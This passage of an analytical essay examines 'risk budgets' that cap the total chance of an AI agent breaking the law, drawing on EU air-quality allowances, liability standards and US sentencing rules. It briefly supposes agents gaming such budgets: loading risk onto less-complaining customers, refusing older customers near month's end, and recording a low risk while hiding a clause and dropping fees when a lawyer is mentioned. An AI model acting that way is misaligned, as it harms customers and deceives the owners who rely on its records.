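2. A limit on the risk of each act leaves the total risk unlimited.
3. The total matters to the people the law protects.
4. So the agent's owner should limit the total.

The furniture agent's figures support the claims about zero tolerance and per-act limits. Handing the doubtful acts to an employee wouldn't remove the need to take some risk, since a photograph's licence is no clearer when a human publishes it. When the legality of every act depends on the same question, a per-act limit caps the probability of any violation across all the acts, but not the number of violations.

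The claim that the total matters is the weakest, because a customer who pays an unlawful fee loses the same amount however many others the firm overcharges. But the total does matter to people who don't yet know whether they will be victims. If a firm with 10,000 customers overcharges three of them a year, picked at random, each customer has a 0.03% chance of being overcharged that year. If it overcharges thirty, the chance is 0.3%. So every customer has a reason in advance to want a low total, as does an owner who could lose her licence.

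The argument gives the owner a reason to stop the agent when its violations reach some total, but it doesn't make the violations below that total acceptable. The word "budget" suggests otherwise, because people who have a travel budget feel free to spend it.

### Laws with a built-in allowance

Some rules do contain a number that people may use up. The European Union's *Directive on Ambient Air Quality and Cleaner Air for Europe* (2024) limits several pollutants and states how often each place may exceed the limit in a calendar year:

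| Pollutant | Limit until 2030 (µg/m³) | Permitted exceedances a year | Limit from 2030 (µg/m³) | Permitted exceedances a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM10, daily average | 50 | 35 | 45 | 18 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, hourly average | 200 | 18 | 200 | 3 |
| Sulphur dioxide, hourly average | 350 | 24 | 350 | 3 |

A city can have 35 days above the daily limit for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) without violating that limit. The definition of a violation includes this allowance, so the city commits one only on the 36th day.

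Other provisions restrict how a city can use its 35 days. A separate limit on the yearly average, now 40 µg/m³ and 20 from 2030, limits how dirty those days can be. States must also measure the air at pollution hotspots, so that low readings in the suburbs don't conceal high pollution on a particular street. But under certain conditions, states may subtract pollution that comes from natural sources.

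The European Parliament's *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe. Recast* requires the state to draw up a plan for cleaning the air when a city exceeds its allowance, but the city doesn't have to shut down. People whose health suffers can claim compensation if the authorities broke the rules on such plans intentionally or negligently.

An allowance suits air pollution because instruments can count the days over the limit, weather partly causes them, and the harm builds up with exposure. The directive also places the duty on states, so a factory that breaks its permit can't defend itself by claiming one of the city's 35 days.

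Penalty points on a driving licence add up towards a limit, as spending does in a budget, but they don't give drivers an allowance of offences. In Great Britain, a driver who collects 12 points within three years normally loses the licence for at least six months. Each offence is illegal and usually brings a fine, even if the driver has no points. The running total only determines when a heavier penalty follows.

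Planetary protection, the effort to keep spacecraft from carrying life from Earth to other worlds, uses a probability limit. The international Committee on Space Research has long advised that a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean under its ice. This is close to a joint chance constraint, since it covers everything that might go wrong on the mission. But the limit applies to each mission separately, so a hundred missions at the limit would together have about a 1% chance of contaminating the ocean. It is also guidance for space agencies, not a criminal prohibition.

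Police and regulators often overlook minor breaches, but that doesn't give drivers a right to exceed the speed limit a few times a year. In the report of their workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that fully automated monitoring could give force to rarely enforced rules in ways that legislators never intended. That risk may be a reason for officials to use discretion, or for legislators to rewrite the rules.

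The law sets no allowance for fraud or assault. A firm that defrauds one customer in 10,000 cannot use its honest dealings with the rest as a defence. Most of the other laws that a law-following agent must obey have no allowance either.

### Two different things to call a budget

A budget can describe what the law allows, as with the 35 days, or it can be a design rule that makes an agent cautious when it doesn't know what is legal. Both kinds of budget can apply to the same activity at once.

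Suppose an AI agent controls a city's traffic, and by 16 November the city has had 30 days above the PM10 limit. It may have five more. Each of the 45 remaining days has a 6% chance of exceeding the limit. If the days are independent, the chance of six or more is about 5%. A lorry ban that halved the daily chance would reduce this to about 0.2%. (Pollution tends to come in spells of several days, so the true figures are probably higher.)

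The law's budget is 35 days, and the city may use all of them. The owner sets a separate budget by limiting the chance of a 36th day to, say, 1%. To stay within that limit, the agent bans lorries even though the city has not yet broken any rule.

The law does not permit the furniture agent to charge even one illegal cancellation fee. The owner might still let the agent charge a fee that has a 0.5% chance of being illegal. If the fee turns out to be illegal, the firm must refund the customer, stop charging the fee, and find out why its estimate was wrong. These duties apply even if the agent stayed within its risk budget, because the budget does not determine what is legal.

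### The objection that the law judges acts

A court hearing a customer's complaint decides whether the fee she was charged was lawful, regardless of how many lawful fees the firm charged that month. A risk budget therefore cannot determine what is legal. This objection is weaker against using the budget as a design rule, because the owner applies it before anyone knows how the court will rule and does not ask the court to accept it.

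The law does give some weight to an actor's record. Under the air-quality directive, penalties must reflect whether an infringement is repeated and how much the offender gained from it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to judge an AI by its record. Under his test, an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all humans and AIs who do the same kind of thing.

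That test uses a rate, so it doesn't limit the total. Suppose delivery services injure someone in one out of 10,000 deliveries, and an AI-run service does so in one out of 20,000. The AI-run service passes the test, but over ten million deliveries it injures 500 people. The test also concerns only whether the AI was careless, so a low accident rate wouldn't excuse an agent that ran someone over on purpose.

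### The objection that a budget permits knowing violations

A limit on only the total probability of breaking the law can still allow a deliberate crime, such as selling the customer list. The obvious fix is to separately forbid actions the agent knows are illegal, so that the budget covers only actions whose legality is honestly in doubt.

With a 1% threshold on each act, the furniture agent had a 95% chance of at least one violation in a year. The owner can therefore be nearly certain that the agent will break the law, although she doesn't know when or against whom. This raises the question of whether she is choosing to break it.

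A construction company that builds enough towers can be almost certain that a worker will die on one of them, but people don't usually say the company killed him knowingly if it took proper precautions. If a faulty crane caused the death, though, and the company could have identified the fault cheaply but chose not to look, its ignorance would be a poor excuse.

A budget helps when exactly one of the hundred photographs is unlicensed. Each has a 1% chance of being the unlicensed one, so a 1% threshold for each photograph would let the agent publish them all, even though it knows that one infringes copyright. Under a total limit of 1%, it could publish only one, and would have to find out which licence is missing before publishing the rest.

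### The objection that budgets trade one person against another

If all the agent's risks share one budget, it can take less risk with photographs and more with doubtful fees. Rahman and colleagues' guard similarly met its overall limit while failing to protect recipients. Separate budgets for each law and each group of people prevent this, but the agent can still shift risk within a group. With one budget for "customers", for example, it can take all its risks with first-time buyers, who are less likely to complain than regular ones. The owner can add a limit for each person, though the agent can do little with very small budgets.

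A risk budget can also encourage an agent to discriminate against people it considers risky. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a law-following agent might learn to refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman, because men commit more violent crime. That could break discrimination law. An agent running low on budget has a further reason to discriminate. If disputes over consent were slightly more common with older customers, the easiest way for the agent to stay within its budget near the end of the month would be to stop serving them.

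The agent has to count the risk that a refusal is illegal. A designer could also forbid the agent to use age, sex and similar traits in its estimates, though it might still use substitutes for them, such as a customer's first name.

### The objection that a written allowance proves recklessness

Suppose a customer sues over the cancellation fee, and her lawyer obtains the agent's ledger. It reads: "Cancellation fee, 1% chance of illegality, approved." The customer could argue that the firm knew of the danger and went ahead. How much this matters depends on the state of mind the law requires:

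| Standard | What the other side has to prove | What the ledger could show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The act took place | Nothing that affects liability |
| Negligence | The firm took less than reasonable care | Which precautions it took or skipped |
| Recklessness | The firm consciously ran a substantial and unjustifiable risk | That it was aware of the risk |
| Knowledge | The firm knew the relevant facts, or deliberately avoided learning them | High estimates, or checks that somebody switched off |

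Strict liability is common in the agent's work. In American civil law, a firm that publishes an unlicensed photograph infringes copyright even if it believed it had a licence, though its good faith may reduce the damages. A careful estimate of the risk is not a defence to such a claim.

The recklessness standard's wording comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, and sets no numerical threshold for risk. Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on the reason for taking it. A surgeon may operate to save a patient's life despite a 5% risk of killing her, while someone who exposes a stranger to a 0.1% risk of death for fun may be reckless.

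A numerical cap therefore can't guarantee that an agent isn't reckless. An agent that used up its permitted risk for trivial gains, as the spacecraft-docking planner did, would create damaging evidence by recording a series of avoidable risks, each taken for a few cents.

Keeping no ledger wouldn't help. Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A 1% doubt is far from a high probability, but an owner who told the agent to stop estimating once the figures became uncomfortable would be close to the textbook case.

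The law also treats doubts about facts differently from doubts about law. Most crimes require some awareness of the facts, but not of the law that forbids the act. A firm that knowingly charges a certain kind of fee usually can't defend itself by saying that it put the chance of illegality at 1%. Awareness of the law matters under some statutes, however. Under the American do-not-call rules, a court may award up to $500 for each unlawful call, and up to three times as much if the caller broke the rules wilfully or knowingly. A record that put the chance of illegality at 60% might help to show that the caller did so.

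### Whose state of mind counts

It is unclear whether an AI agent can be reckless or know anything in the legal sense. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at their workshop discussed two approaches. Realists look for the mental state that the subject actually experiences, while interpretivists attribute whatever mental state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. The participants were evenly split on which approach to apply to humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems.

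On the interpretivist approach, the number in the ledger doesn't settle what the agent believes. Suppose the agent records a 0.1% risk for the cancellation clause, but hides the clause from customers and drops the fee whenever somebody mentions a lawyer. The best explanation of its behaviour may be that it believes the clause is unlawful.

Copies of the same model add another difficulty, because one may learn from a lawyer that the clause is illegal while another, which never received the message, keeps charging the fee. O'Keefe suggests that courts may need new doctrines for AI mental states and for deciding when several copies of a model count as one actor. Until such doctrines exist, the firm would be wise to share legal advice given to one copy with all the others before any of them charges the fee again.

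Some rules avoid the problem by not requiring anyone to intend the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which cover AI systems that manipulate people even if no human meant them to.

### How American courts judge a compliance programme

American sentencing rules encourage firms to assess their legal risks, whereas treating a written estimate of risk as enough to prove recklessness would discourage them. When a court sentences an organisation for a federal crime, it can reduce the fine if the organisation had an effective *compliance programme*, a system for preventing and detecting crime within it. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the programme must be "generally effective", but a failure to prevent the crime in question doesn't necessarily show that it wasn't.

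The manual requires the organisation to assess regularly how serious and how likely each possible crime is, and to concentrate on the most serious and most likely. For example, a firm whose sales staff can set prices has to guard against price-fixing, and one whose sales staff can choose how to describe a product has to guard against fraud. This resembles risk allocation, but the organisation has to use its assessment to *reduce* the risk, and the manual sets no figure below which crime is acceptable.

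Several other conditions would apply to an AI agent without much change:

- The organisation has to monitor and audit its work, and give people a way to report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation.
- It must try to keep people with a known history of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority. The furniture firm might likewise withdraw an agent version that has knowingly broken the law.
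- After a crime, it has to take reasonable steps to repair the harm and prevent a repetition. Similar misconduct later on casts doubt on the whole programme.

Small organisations may meet the conditions informally, for instance if the owner walks around and supervises the work. But the furniture firm's owner would see little of an agent's work this way if it acts thousands of times a day, so she would need something like a weekly report from the ledger.

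Under the rules, a budget could also count against a firm. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Determining the Fine* (2005), part of an earlier edition, adds points to an organisation's culpability score if its managers take part in a crime, condone it or are wilfully ignorant of it, or if tolerance of the offence was pervasive among staff with substantial authority. A memo that allowed three frauds a year would be strong evidence of condoning fraud. It could also expose the company's directors to liability because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, directors who intentionally cause a corporation to break the law breach their duty of good faith.

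A memo would look quite different if it required the agent to stop once its unresolved doubts reached a certain total, especially if it also required the agent to reduce each doubt first. Even so, the firm couldn't count on a lower fine. *DOJ and Sentencing Commission Guidelines* (2023) cites the Commission's review of thirty years of cases, in which only 11 organisations, or 0.5%, received a lower culpability score for an effective compliance programme. In fiscal year 2025, the Commission recorded 36 cases in which courts applied the rules on fines, and in 35 of them the organisation had no programme. Firms with good programmes may rarely reach sentencing, so these figures don't show that programmes fail to prevent crime.

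The sentencing rules also apply only after a conviction, so a good programme can affect the size of the penalty but doesn't undo the crime. Similarly, a risk ledger may show that a firm was careful, but it can't make an unlawful fee lawful.

### A combined rule

A budget for doubt can avoid many of these problems if it is one part of a larger rule:

1. **Refuse known illegality.** If the facts are clear and the law is settled, the agent refuses an illegal act. No remaining balance, deadline or order from the owner changes that.
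2. **Limit the doubt in each act.** The agent first makes any check that costs little compared with the harm at stake. If the remaining risk is still above a cap, it doesn't act and refers the question to a person.
3. **Limit the total for each law and each group of people.** The agent charges the remaining risk to the right account and doesn't act if the balance is too small. It charges a shared legal question once, and caps the number of acts that depend on the answer.

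The accounts alone would not be enough, because without the cap the agent could use a whole year's account on one very doubtful act against one person.

The agent needs the outright refusal as well as the cap, even though a known crime is far above any cap. An owner will sometimes want to override the cap, for example when her lawyer is confident that an act is legal and the agent doubts it, but she should not be able to override the refusal of a known crime. Because only the cap can be overridden, an owner with bad intentions has a reason to argue that a plain crime is merely doubtful. The override therefore needs its own ceiling, which might let her approve a risk of at most 5%.

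Here is the rule applied to a year of the furniture agent's doubtful work, with a cap of 0.5% on each act:

| | Photographs | Old customer records | Cancellation fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Photographers | Former customers | Customers who cancel |
| Acts the firm wants | 720 | 360 | 120 |
| Risk of each act | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1%, shared by all |
| Yearly limit | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Acts allowed without further checks | 25 | 20 | 0 |

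The fees are not allowed, because their 1% risk is above the cap. If a lawyer approves the clause, the doubt about whether it is lawful falls to about 0.11%, as in the earlier example. The agent can then count that risk once against the account, and the owner might allow up to 50 fees until a court or regulator confirms that the clause is lawful.

If a licence search cuts each photograph's risk from 0.2% to 0.02%, the agent can publish 250 photographs. For the other 470, the firm has to take its own pictures or do without. The agent can keep 20 of the old customer records and has to refer the other 340 to the owner, who may be able to settle most of them with a single retention policy.

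If the agent uses up the photograph and record accounts and counts the risk of the fee question once, the chance of any violation in the year is at most about 7.1%, compared with 95% under the 1% threshold. The expected number of violations falls from 3 to about 0.12. Fees account for nearly half of that 0.12, although they add only 0.11 percentage points to the bound on the probability, because one wrong answer would make all 50 fees illegal.

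The rule also handles the harder cases from earlier. The agent can't sell the customer list or delete records that a regulator has demanded, however much of its risk budget is left. It can still send the warning about the swing seat after a busy morning if product-safety warnings have a separate budget.

### What the combined rule leaves unsolved

The rule still treats similar people differently. The first 50 customers who cancel pay a fee, and they could reasonably object that the 51st pays nothing just because the owner has reached the cap. She could avoid this by suspending the fee for everyone until she has a firmer answer on whether it is lawful, but then she would lose the income from a clause that is probably lawful.

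A court may also view the ledger less favorably than the owner intended. She can improve her position by recording which checks the agent made and why each act was worth its risk, but a judge may still not see a 0.11% risk as a sign of care, particularly if the clause turns out to be illegal and the 50 customers are in court.

The most serious remaining objection is about who chooses the numbers. European legislators set the permitted PM10 days at 35 and later reduced them to 18, after consulting experts and voting in public. The Commission must review the standards by the end of 2030. The furniture firm's owner chooses 0.5% alone, and the risk falls largely on customers who have no say in it and may never hear of it.

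She can answer that any business charging fees that may be unlawful imposes some such risk, and that most never write down how much. Under her limit, customers keep their right to sue over every unlawful fee, but many will never discover that a fee was unlawful, so that right doesn't protect them much. If she wants the limit to have more authority than her own judgment gives it, she could publish it or let a regulator or consumer body set it.
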